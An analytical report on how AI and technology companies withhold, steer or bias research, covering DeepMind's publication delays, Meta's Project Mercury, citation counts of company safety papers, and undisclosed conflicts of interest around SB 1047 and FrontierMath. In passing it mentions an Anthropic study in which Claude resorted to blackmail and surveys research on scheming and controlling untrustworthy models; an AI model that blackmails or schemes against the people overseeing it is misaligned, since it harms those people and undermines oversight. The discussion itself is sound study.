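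Most of this concerns commercial advantage, and a six-month delay does little to hide a danger permanently. A more troubling claim is that DeepMind held back research showing that Google's models performed worse than others. That would be selective publication of the kind in the example. But according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that the company had held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company that only wanted to look better than its rival would have published that work. Managers may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel or feared that attackers would use the weaknesses.

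The same spring, Google delayed publishing a safety report, and outsiders noticed within weeks because the company had promised to publish it. The papers that DeepMind's reviewers may have stopped were much harder to detect, because nobody outside the company was expecting them. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a key safety report, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers made that accusation in August over the delay.

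### Meta's research on its own users

The evidence about Meta is stronger because some of the documents are public. They concern Facebook and Instagram rather than AI, but Meta also develops frontier AI, and the documents give a rare view of how a technology company treats findings that could hurt its main product.

Leaked research can overstate a harm, just as a press release can. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave the Wall Street Journal internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. One presentation from 2019 contained the sentence "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*. A more carefully worded slide from March 2020 reported that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. That figure reflects what the girls believed, and only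 about times when they were already unhappy, so it doesn't establish that Instagram harmed a third of them.

The public statements were much milder. In May 2021 the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, said that research suggested the app's effect on teenagers' mental health was "quite small". Surveys like these can't prove him wrong, but parents and legislators could hardly judge his claim without knowing about the surveys.

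Meta also ran an experiment that could have provided better evidence. In 2020 its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on "Project Mercury", which measured the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. American school districts suing Meta obtained the internal documents and allege that the company called off further work instead of publishing, according to Carrier Management (2025). Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the methodology was flawed, as The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reports.

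That objection has some merit, because people know when they have quit Facebook, and those who expected to feel better may have reported an improvement whatever the real effect. But a company can publish a flawed study and explain its flaws, or run a better one. Meta also might not have abandoned the project if people had felt worse without Facebook.

The school districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. The quoted Mercury results contradict that statement only indirectly, because they are about people who stopped using Facebook, not teenage girls in particular. Reuters corrected its story about the filing, Horwitz's (2025) *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, to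 remove an early mention of Instagram.

Juries have begun to rule on such accusations. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken state consumer law and set a penalty of $375 million. The accusations included hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation and about the company's effects on children's mental health. Meta said that it is open about the difficulty of removing harmful content and would appeal, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). A day later a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. That case depended mainly on the apps' addictive design, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), but the jury also concluded that executives knew of the danger.

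A larger trial opened in August, in which a group of states accused Meta of concealing research on teenage addiction (The Irish Times, *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). Within about a week, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child safety to settle the claims of 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The settlement ended the trial and left the accusation of concealment unproven. The New Mexico verdict, which Meta is contesting, is therefore the firmest evidence here that a company hid what it knew.

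These disclosures also came late. The public learned about Project Mercury in November 2025, about five years after the study, a delay longer than the three years ChatGPT had existed. If evidence about an AI model took that long to become public, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

### Telling good reasons from bad ones

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some research private. Most of these reasons apply to only part of a study, so a company can often publish the main result without the sensitive details.

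| Reason | What a company may need to withhold | What it can usually still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | The exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, or methods that would make other models more dangerous | The fact that the safeguards failed, and how often |
| Users' privacy | Conversations and personal records | Totals and averages |
| Security | Unpatched flaws and details of the company's defences | The number of flaws at once, and the details after repair |
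| Unfinished work | An early result that may be a mistake | The final result, or a note that the company abandoned the study |
| Contaminated tests | Test questions that future models could learn during training | Scores, and questions the company no longer uses |

Claude's blackmail raised another worry about contamination, that texts about AI misbehaving may teach models to misbehave. The AI researcher Alex Turner calls this "self-fulfilling misalignment". Developers could use it as an excuse for never publishing bad news, but *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that Turner doubts self-censorship would make a difference among the trillions of words in training data. He suggests that developers filter the data instead.

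Safety research often goes unpublished because writing a good paper takes weeks, and a safety team may prefer to spend that time fixing the next model. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that benign reasons like this one probably explain most unpublished safety work.

Outsiders who know that a company is withholding something can check whether it is withholding more than its reason justifies. For example, privacy justifies OpenAI's refusal to share conversations with outside economists, but it would not justify hiding an average about job losses, since OpenAI has published its finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Outsiders can also check whether the company applies the same standard to flattering results, and whether it releases the details once the danger has passed. They cannot make any of these checks on a study they have never heard of.

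Companies may also withhold research with good results. *On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping useful safety techniques secret for commercial gain. A developer might want to be the only one whose models are safe, or to comply with a future law before its rivals can. It might also hide a safeguard that works but costs too much, to avoid criticism for not using it. There is some evidence of similar behaviour at self-driving car companies, where employees told interviewers that crash data gave their company a competitive edge. Safety hoarding leaves users of other companies' products less safe, though it doesn't make the company's own products look safer than they are.

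The evidence that AI developers hoard or suppress safety research is mostly anecdotal, and the anecdotes conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that the company doesn't publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that it does publish most of its research relevant to existential risk, though he acknowledged that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects. All three may be right, since they worked on different topics and the company may treat those topics differently. At Anthropic, a lead researcher said that staff were "generally very free to publish" but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. This is encouraging, but it is one employee's informal account of their employer.

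The post proposes several remedies, including support for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. This could reduce hoarding, but warnings shared only among the four companies would not inform the public, and it is unclear how binding the agreement is. Quick, informal research notes would make publishing less work, which would help most when nobody meant to hide the findings.

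A law could instead require companies to publish safety research. The post acknowledges that this would be hard to enforce, and that companies might respond by relabelling safety research as product development or by doing less of it. The risk that they would do less is serious, because a company that must announce any harm it discovers can avoid that duty by not looking for harms.

The most promising proposal would let outside auditors see all of a company's safety research under a non-disclosure agreement. In the invented example, an auditor could report, without revealing private data or dangerous methods, that the company had run ten studies and withheld four, all unfavourable. Readers would then know that the six published papers were a biased sample. But the auditor would still depend on the company's records, and employees who expected an audit might drop an awkward project before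 anyone wrote it down.

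## How company research shapes the safety agenda

A company's influence over a field's agenda is hard to observe because an auditor might find an awkward study that the company finished and shelved, but not a study that nobody began. Researchers have tried to measure this influence by counting who publishes safety research, who gets cited, and which topics hardly anyone writes about. Their counts show that a few companies get a very large share of the attention, but it is much less clear that these companies have distorted what everyone else studies.

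### Shares of papers and citations

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies with six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. To find the safety research, they first kept papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of 23 terms, such as "safety", "bias" or "evaluation", which removed about half. They then used an OpenAI language model to narrow the rest to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Finally, they used a model to put each paper into one of eight categories, such as testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, or *alignment*, which means making a model behave as people intend.

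Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half of its citations. These are the adjusted totals for all the generative AI research, not only safety:

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
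| – Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| – Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| – OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| – Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| – Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

The companies wrote 30% of the papers but received 60% of the citations. In safety and reliability they wrote 37% of the papers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than any of the universities. The companies also devoted a larger share of their published research to safety, about one paper in six compared with one in eight at the universities.

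These shares cover only eleven institutions, not the whole field. The totals also depend heavily on a few famous papers. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper has 13,000 citations, more than all of Anthropic's papers combined, and including it would raise OpenAI's total by almost three quarters. Company papers are also not always cited much more than university papers. Microsoft's averaged 32 citations and the University of Washington's averaged 30.

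*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) classifies papers by who funded them rather than who employed their authors. It uses the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers on all kinds of AI research from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, the median paper with industry funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none.

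Some of their more striking claims are less well supported than these medians. They report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% in the other groups. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. (A group has an h-index of 50 if 50 of its papers have at least 50 citations each.) This calculation favours small groups, and the industry-funded group was by far the smallest. For example, four papers with four citations each have an h-index of 4, which is 100% of the group. Eight papers with four citations each also have an h-index of 4, but that is only 50% of the group.

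Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and interpret it to mean that funding type explains 13.3% of the variation. The share explained is the square of the correlation, or about 2%. Their results also show that the other two groups favoured their own kind more strongly than industry-funded papers did, although the paper's title attributes "greater insularity" to industry-funded papers.

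### Testing before release and harms in use

According to Strauss and colleagues, company research increasingly focuses on alignment and on testing models before release, and less on bias. They think companies neglect what happens once people use the products. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers mentioned any of eight areas the researchers considered high-risk, such as medicine, misinformation or addictive features. The share for universities was only slightly higher, at 6%.

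The difference between companies and universities is also uneven. Dividing the number of papers in each area by each group's total gives these rates:

| Area | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Effects on behaviour | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
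| Audits and disclosure | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Excluding medicine and misinformation, the companies published slightly more in these areas than the universities, about 35 papers per thousand compared with 32. They were twice as likely to write about accuracy, but inaccuracy annoys customers as well as being a safety problem. The table therefore supports a narrower complaint than the one Strauss and colleagues make: both groups published little about harms in use, and the companies published especially little about medicine and misinformation.

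The rates are also rough, because they come from keyword searches. Any generative AI paper with "financial" in its abstract counted towards finance, and only 18% of those papers were about safety. The search for effects on behaviour used words such as "addictive" and "persuasion", so it would miss a paper on loneliness that used none of them. The sample also did not include company system cards, where developers report some tests of persuasion.

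The distinction between research before and after release is also unclear. Each paper could have only one category, so the alignment category includes some studies of *sycophancy*, a model's habit of flattering or agreeing with its users. The researchers had two language models recheck the testing papers, and the models classified only 15% to 35% as dealing substantively with products in use. The proportions seem to have been similar for companies and universities.

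Later studies of major conferences found the same scarcity. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated measurements and only 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of AI ethics papers. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) found that developers' technical documents gave little attention to chatbot addiction or to deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because AI does the task. It also found that only ten of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 concerned users' thinking or mental health.

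### The 2024 map of company research

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams had earlier tried to help funders avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Their first version omitted some relevant papers because of an error in their code. They apologised, issued a corrected version on 25 September 2024 and left the original online.

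| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Models that are safe by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately built examples of misbehaviour | 1 |
| Safety when many AI systems interact | 0 |
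| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 0 |

A low count of publications might only mean that companies keep their work private, so Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each topic would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or improve its products. Human feedback, for example, was invented as a safety technique but also improved products by making chatbots more helpful. The researchers predicted that safety by design, interacting systems and deliberately built examples of misbehaviour would stay neglected without outside funding.

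The last prediction looked doubtful after Anthropic published its blackmail study nine months later and used similar scenarios to test remedies in 2026. A company may therefore study a subject that seems to offer it little commercial benefit, or outsiders may misjudge what benefits it. But the main conferences have hardly filled the gaps, as Silva found three papers on built examples of misbehaviour and 19 on interacting systems in six years.

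Strauss and colleagues write that their results broadly confirm this earlier work. The results do agree on the companies' interest in alignment, but the 2024 study can't confirm that they neglect harms that arise in use, because it deliberately excluded research on systems already released.

### How companies can influence outside researchers

A company's choice of research topics matters more because the company could also influence what outsiders study. It could do this in several ways without asking anyone to change a conclusion.

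Gnewuch and Ruas cite a study that found a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions had moved to industry. A professor who leaves for a company stops supervising students on their previous research questions, and students who hope to work in industry too may choose thesis topics that appeal to companies. Researchers also leave companies, as the economist Tom Cunningham did when he moved from OpenAI to METR, and they may take up questions that their former employer avoided.

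**Grants and fellowships.** The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, runs an AI Safety Fund for independent research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Such a fund can influence the agenda by choosing which topics to invite, even if it never interferes with a result. OpenAI's economics grants, for example, come with suggested questions. A fellowship may have a longer effect, because a student who spends a year on a sponsor's question may build a career on it. Still, companies are far from the main source of money for AI research in general. In the data that Gnewuch and Ruas collected, industry funded about 10% of papers, and public bodies and non-profits funded 51%. (Companies' true share is probably higher, since authors don't always acknowledge funding.)

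**Access to models.** Anyone can try to trick a released chatbot into misbehaving, but finding out whether it makes people dependent usually requires records of long-term use or a costly study of volunteers. This pushes outsiders towards studying attacks on models, the subject of 19% of the safety papers in Silva's sample. Strauss and colleagues say that partnerships with companies typically restrict access tightly and require the company's approval to publish. Companies can also miss some uses of their models. In early 2025, Anthropic's Clio system analysed conversations in the company's app but not those in products that other businesses had built with Claude.

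*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the US government's budget for non-defence academic AI research was at one point $1.5 billion, and that Google spent the same amount on DeepMind alone. Researchers with little computing power choose questions that don't require much of it. Delaney and colleagues noted that interpretability suits universities because it doesn't need the largest models and readily produces papers. It was also the most common safety topic in Silva's sample, with 35% of papers, though the companies' own enthusiasm for it may be part of the reason.

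**Published lists of priorities.** Silva's study criticises AI safety for ignoring racism, but it takes its definition of safety from companies' risk frameworks and adapts its list of safety topics partly from Anthropic's published research agenda. Silva chose these sources to measure what the dominant definition leaves out. As a result, the study classified most work on racial bias in language models as ethics rather than safety from the start. Silva acknowledges this and therefore also checked how often safety papers mentioned race at all. Only 8 of the 2,182 did so in their abstracts.

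In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Chalkidis and Søgaard report that leading developers now organise their work on values around very similar aims. The phrase has also spread to the companies' critics. Strauss and colleagues define alignment as including work to make AI systems "functional, helpful, and harmless". The concept is useful, but it directs attention to how a model answers a request, and a chatbot that is pleasant and harmless in every reply could still leave someone isolated after a year of daily use.

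### Does dominance mean distortion?

None of these examples shows that outside researchers would otherwise have studied something else. The field's overall mix of topics can change even if nobody is influenced. Suppose universities devote 30% of their safety papers to harms in use and companies devote 10%. If universities write 80 of every 100 papers, the share for the whole field is

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%.

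If the companies then expand until they write 60 of every 100, it falls to

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%.

The field now pays much less attention to harms from AI systems in use, although no researcher has changed priorities. If companies were steering the universities, the share of university research devoted to these harms would also fall from 30%. Strauss and colleagues do not test for this.

Conference data offer some evidence that safety research has not simply displaced research on present harms. In Silva's sample, safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, although at the technical conferences alone ethics had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. The data don't separate company authors from university authors, so they can't show who influenced whom. Who leads the research also varies by subject. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that in research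 on AI bias, companies often take part in collaborations but universities more often lead them.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy concerned with existential risk. In the summary of their working paper, they write that these concerns "have taken precedence" over issues such as bias. Silva's findings suggest that academics have not simply followed the companies. Only 28 papers, or 1.3% of the safety papers, were on the topics closest to catastrophic risks, such as scheming and tests for dangerous abilities. This number understates the companies' own interest because they publish much of this work outside conferences.

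Companies surely lead in alignment partly because they have the models and can change how they train them. But they have an even greater advantage in studying the harms that arise when people use the models, because they hold the records of what users do. Lack of access therefore can't explain why they publish so little about medicine and misinformation. They may fear lawsuits, want to protect users' privacy, or prefer to keep such findings internal. Lack of access better explains why universities neglect these harms. If it is the main reason, academics who gain access to usage data should start publishing on them, and researchers could check this by comparing those academics' topics before and after.

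Citations may reflect quality, but they also reflect fame and usefulness. Thousands of papers cite Meta's PyTorch because their authors used the software, whatever they were studying. Topic does not seem to explain the companies' advantage. When Strauss and colleagues accounted for topic, a company paper still had up to about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with 2% or less for a university paper. To separate quality from reputation, researchers could ask experts to rate papers without seeing who wrote them, or follow the same scientists before and after they join a company. If a scientist's citations jump while the ratings stay the same, the employer's name or resources probably account for the difference.

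Some neglected topics may deserve less attention than others. *Studying People to Study AI* provides a partial check, with ratings of four risks from 93 respondents, mostly academics. They considered biased decisions both imminent and serious, so any neglect of bias is hard to defend on grounds of importance. They considered the erosion of skills imminent but less serious, which gives some support to researchers who give it lower priority. Lawsuits and incident records could provide another check, although they favour harms that are easy to notice over gradual ones, such as a slow decline in someone's writing.

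The most ordinary explanation may be cost. Respondents to the same survey named lack of time and lack of funding as the biggest obstacles to research with human participants. One interviewee had planned a study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. An academic who needs publications would often choose the computational paper even if no AI company existed. Chalkidis and Søgaard include the appeal of easier research among their five explanations for the neglect of deskilling and addiction, alongside legal requirements, commercial incentives, the difficulty of detecting slow harms, and industry's capture of academic research. They say the list rests heavily on their own perception. They also found broadly similar priorities at FAccT, a conference known for critical work on AI's social effects, where one would expect companies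 to have less influence.

A funder could test whether cost or company influence limits academic studies of users by offering universities generous grants for such studies. If many academics applied, money would have been the obstacle. Researchers could detect the influence of company grants by comparing applicants who narrowly won one with those who narrowly missed out. The two groups should be similar in ability and interests, so if the winners later moved towards the sponsor's topics and the others did not, the grant would be the likely cause. The Frontier Model Forum could enable this comparison by giving independent researchers its scores for all applicants, including those it rejected. Authors would also need to disclose their other ties to companies.

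## Undisclosed interests in research and advocacy

Companies in the United States have to report what they spend on lobbying. But a professor who owns part of an AI company, or a researcher whose work a developer has paid for, can usually sign an article about AI laws without disclosing the tie, unless the publisher asks. Readers can allow for such ties only if they know about them. In two cases from 2024, one involving a policy article and the other a mathematics test, many readers were unaware of the ties.

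### Five authors of a policy article

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. On 24 September, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They mentioned SB 1047 as an example of disagreement among experts but took no explicit position on it. Newsom vetoed the bill five days later and also appealed to evidence, though nothing indicates that the article influenced him.

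At the time, Transformer, an AI policy publication, noticed a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based policy" from academics, executives and politicians, and took them to imply that SB 1047 was not evidence-based.

The article listed only a university or research institute for each of its seventeen authors. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell pointed out that five of the seventeen also had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect.

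| Author | Affiliation in the article | Tie the article left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fei-Fei Li | Stanford University | Co-founder of World Labs |
| Percy Liang | Stanford University | Co-founder of Together AI |
| Joelle Pineau | McGill University | Vice president of AI research at Meta |
| Ion Stoica | University of California, Berkeley | Co-founder of Databricks and Anyscale |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Inria, a French research institute | Co-founder of :probabl |

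In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" and were giving their personal views. The note named no companies, and the three critics did not consider it disclosure. They called the ties "conveniently hidden", which is a little strong, since Pineau's job at Meta was public knowledge. But a legislator's assistant who saw seventeen academic affiliations would have had no reason to look further.

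Knowing about the ties would not refute the article. Twelve other people signed it, and some of its recommendations could burden AI companies, including more transparency about advanced models, a possible registry for them and a system for reporting harms. The ties matter most for the sentence about a high standard of evidence. The article doesn't say how much evidence would be enough, so a policymaker applying that standard has to rely on the authors' judgement. If the standard is set too high, legislation comes late or never, and companies like those in the table avoid its costs.

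In July 2025 all seventeen authors, with three others, published a revised version in a scientific journal, and this time they listed their outside ties in detail. They included World Labs, Databricks, Anyscale and Together AI, and also ties that the critics had not mentioned, such as Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta and Yejin Choi's consulting for Nvidia, though it is unclear from the list whether these existed in 2024. They removed the sentence about a high evidentiary standard, warned that industries have used demands for evidence to justify inaction, and recommended that governments require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices. Two of the original authors, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, had also discussed the critique with the people who wrote it.

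### What OpenAI owned in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, created to test AI models. Epoch kept almost all the problems secret, because a model that had seen the answers in training could repeat them. When Epoch announced the test in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%. OpenAI also used the result in its marketing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On the day of the o3 announcement, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

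In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. The Decoder puts their number at more than 60. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said OpenAI's contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier.

Epoch's contract barred it from naming OpenAI but, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch disclosed this to only some of them.

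The acknowledgements mentioned OpenAI, but it had also commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

The set of 50 was supposed to let Epoch check OpenAI's results independently. Besiroglu wrote about it as if it already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that his team was still developing the set and could not vouch for o3's score until they had tested the model themselves. He personally believed the score was legitimate.

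Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed, verbally, not to train its models on the problems. OpenAI staff also denied using them to guide o3's development. Readers of the forum post replied that a developer can gain from having the problems without training on them, because it can test many versions of a model and keep the best. In an invented example, a company tests 20 versions, and each has a 20% chance of solving any one of 300 problems. Luck alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of

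√(0.2 × 0.8 / 300) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. The best of 20 results is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the company would probably announce a score of about 24% for a model whose real rate is 20%. Nobody would have cheated. An effect of this size could not turn 2% into 25%, so it would explain little of o3's improvement, but it could easily decide which of two close rivals looks better.

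OpenAI's access matters more than its money for interpreting o3's score, but the December acknowledgement didn't mention the access. Epoch concedes it should have explained this sooner.

The mathematicians had a separate grievance. Some forum readers thought contributors had meant to help warn of dangerous AI, but had instead given OpenAI a target for improving its models. Another thought that informing the world about AI's progress was probably worth that downside. Either view is defensible, but contributors who didn't know about OpenAI's involvement could not consider the question before agreeing to help.

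Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to announce both publicly. Its public pages have since become much more informative. Epoch now states on the FrontierMath page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch's *Our funding* lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and discloses that Epoch invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. It gives the size of nearly every large donation, including about $48 million since 2022 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, but not what the companies paid, so readers still can't work out how much of Epoch's income comes from developers whose models it tests.

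### Counting company ties

Nobody knows how common undisclosed ties are, but Bosten and Kleinberg counted visible ones in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*. NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computer science that led to chatbots. By their definition, 27.65% of the 58,687 papers they examined had a conflict of interest. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, then rose to more than a third in 2024.

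Bosten and Kleinberg counted a paper as having a conflict of interest if at least one author gave a company as an affiliation. A program searched the affiliations for abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH" and for names such as Meta and OpenAI. About 90% of the papers it found also had an author from outside industry. Bosten and Kleinberg did not examine what the papers concluded, so a Google employee's paper on Finnish grammar counts the same as one that finds Google's own model safe. They stress that having a conflict doesn't mean acting on it.

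The method can only find ties that authors printed on their papers, so it would have classified *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* as purely academic. The figure of one in three therefore almost certainly undercounts papers whose authors have company ties and overstates how many papers are biased.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues tried to estimate how often authors fail to disclose industry funding. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, but a search of a large database turned up only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledge Facebook or Meta as a funder. The comparison is inexact, because it compares people with papers and such databases miss some acknowledgements. But a funded academic usually writes several papers, so one would expect a larger number. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found authors who disclosed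 industry funding but declared no competing interests in the same paper.

Bosten and Kleinberg guess that researchers consider their industry ties irrelevant to their work, and that the norms of the field allow this. They don't think these authors were hiding anything. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for language technology, doesn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest, although many journals where the same people publish do. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a checkbox to the submission form.

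### A disclosure that names the profitable recommendations

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) discloses interests in far more detail. This research agenda ranks ways to protect AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse. Its disclosure statement follows the conflict-of-interest policy of RAND, a research organisation where several of the twelve authors work, and covers four authors. Three work for Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for developers and governments, and two of those three co-founded it and own shares. The fourth co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring AI agents.

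The statement then explains which recommendations could earn these companies money. Irregular might profit from standards for red-teaming and protocols for auditing AI companies. Its staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop in which experts ranked the priorities. RAND gave its peer reviewers the whole statement before they read the paper, and asked them whether the method could have favoured the authors' companies and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

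A disclosure that gives more than employers' names helps readers see which findings to check. For example, experts rated specifications for red-teaming as the second most cost-effective priority on the list. That rating may well be correct, but someone who has read the disclosure will want to see how the organisers put the question to the experts.

The disclosure could have gone further. It omits the reviewers' conclusions. The title page lists one author's affiliation with Palo Alto Networks, a large cybersecurity company that could plausibly gain from greater spending on AI security, but the disclosure doesn't discuss it.

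The companies' interests here are also the opposite of those in the 2024 policy article. A company that sells security tests gains when people take AI risks seriously, whereas a company that might face regulation gains when they don't. A rule would need to cover both kinds of company to address the whole problem.

### Biases that disclosure does not reveal

Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a study, but it doesn't remove the bias or show where it entered. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe an experiment on the 2020 US election, run jointly by Meta and academics, in which some people stopped using the company's platforms. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among them. The P value was 0.015 but rose to 0.076 after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, so they did not count the result as significant. In an earlier study of how Facebook benefits its users' well-being,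 Meta's researchers had accepted any P value below 0.1, a threshold the election result would have met even after the correction.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the well-being study dates from 2010 and social scientists became stricter about such thresholds over the next decade. But readers of both papers could know about Meta's involvement and still miss the difference in thresholds.

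In the same election project, Meta took 63 temporary measures against harmful content while the research was under way. Reviewers and editors didn't know about the measures when they accepted the papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures the pollution. Meta's role as a research partner was public, and the researchers had registered their plans in advance.

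Companies can also influence a field by choosing whom to fund. Makers of drugs for irregular heartbeats supported scientists whose methods tended to find the drugs safe and effective, and many became prominent as a result. None of them had to change a conclusion to please a sponsor. Even if they had all disclosed their funding, the published evidence as a whole would still have leaned towards the companies.

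A related tactic is to fund or promote sound research on other causes of a harm that the company's own product contributes to. Tobacco companies promoted studies of how asbestos causes lung cancer, and Coca-Cola has funded research on the link between inactivity and obesity. A disclosure would identify the funder of such a study, but readers would still have to work out why the funder chose that topic.

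A study's funding source can still be a useful warning. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition research in which studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies with no industry money.

### Does the tobacco comparison assume bad faith?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* asks readers to guess the origin of three quotations that are hard to tell apart, each demanding more evidence before governments act. One comes from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about smoking, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about SB 1047.

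This demonstration is clever but proves less than it seems to. People who ask for more evidence sound much the same whether the danger is real or imaginary, and anyone could assemble a similar quiz from warnings about technologies that turned out to be harmless. The tobacco companies' demands were dishonest because the companies had concealed research on the harm for decades. The 2024 quotation comes with no evidence of similar concealment.

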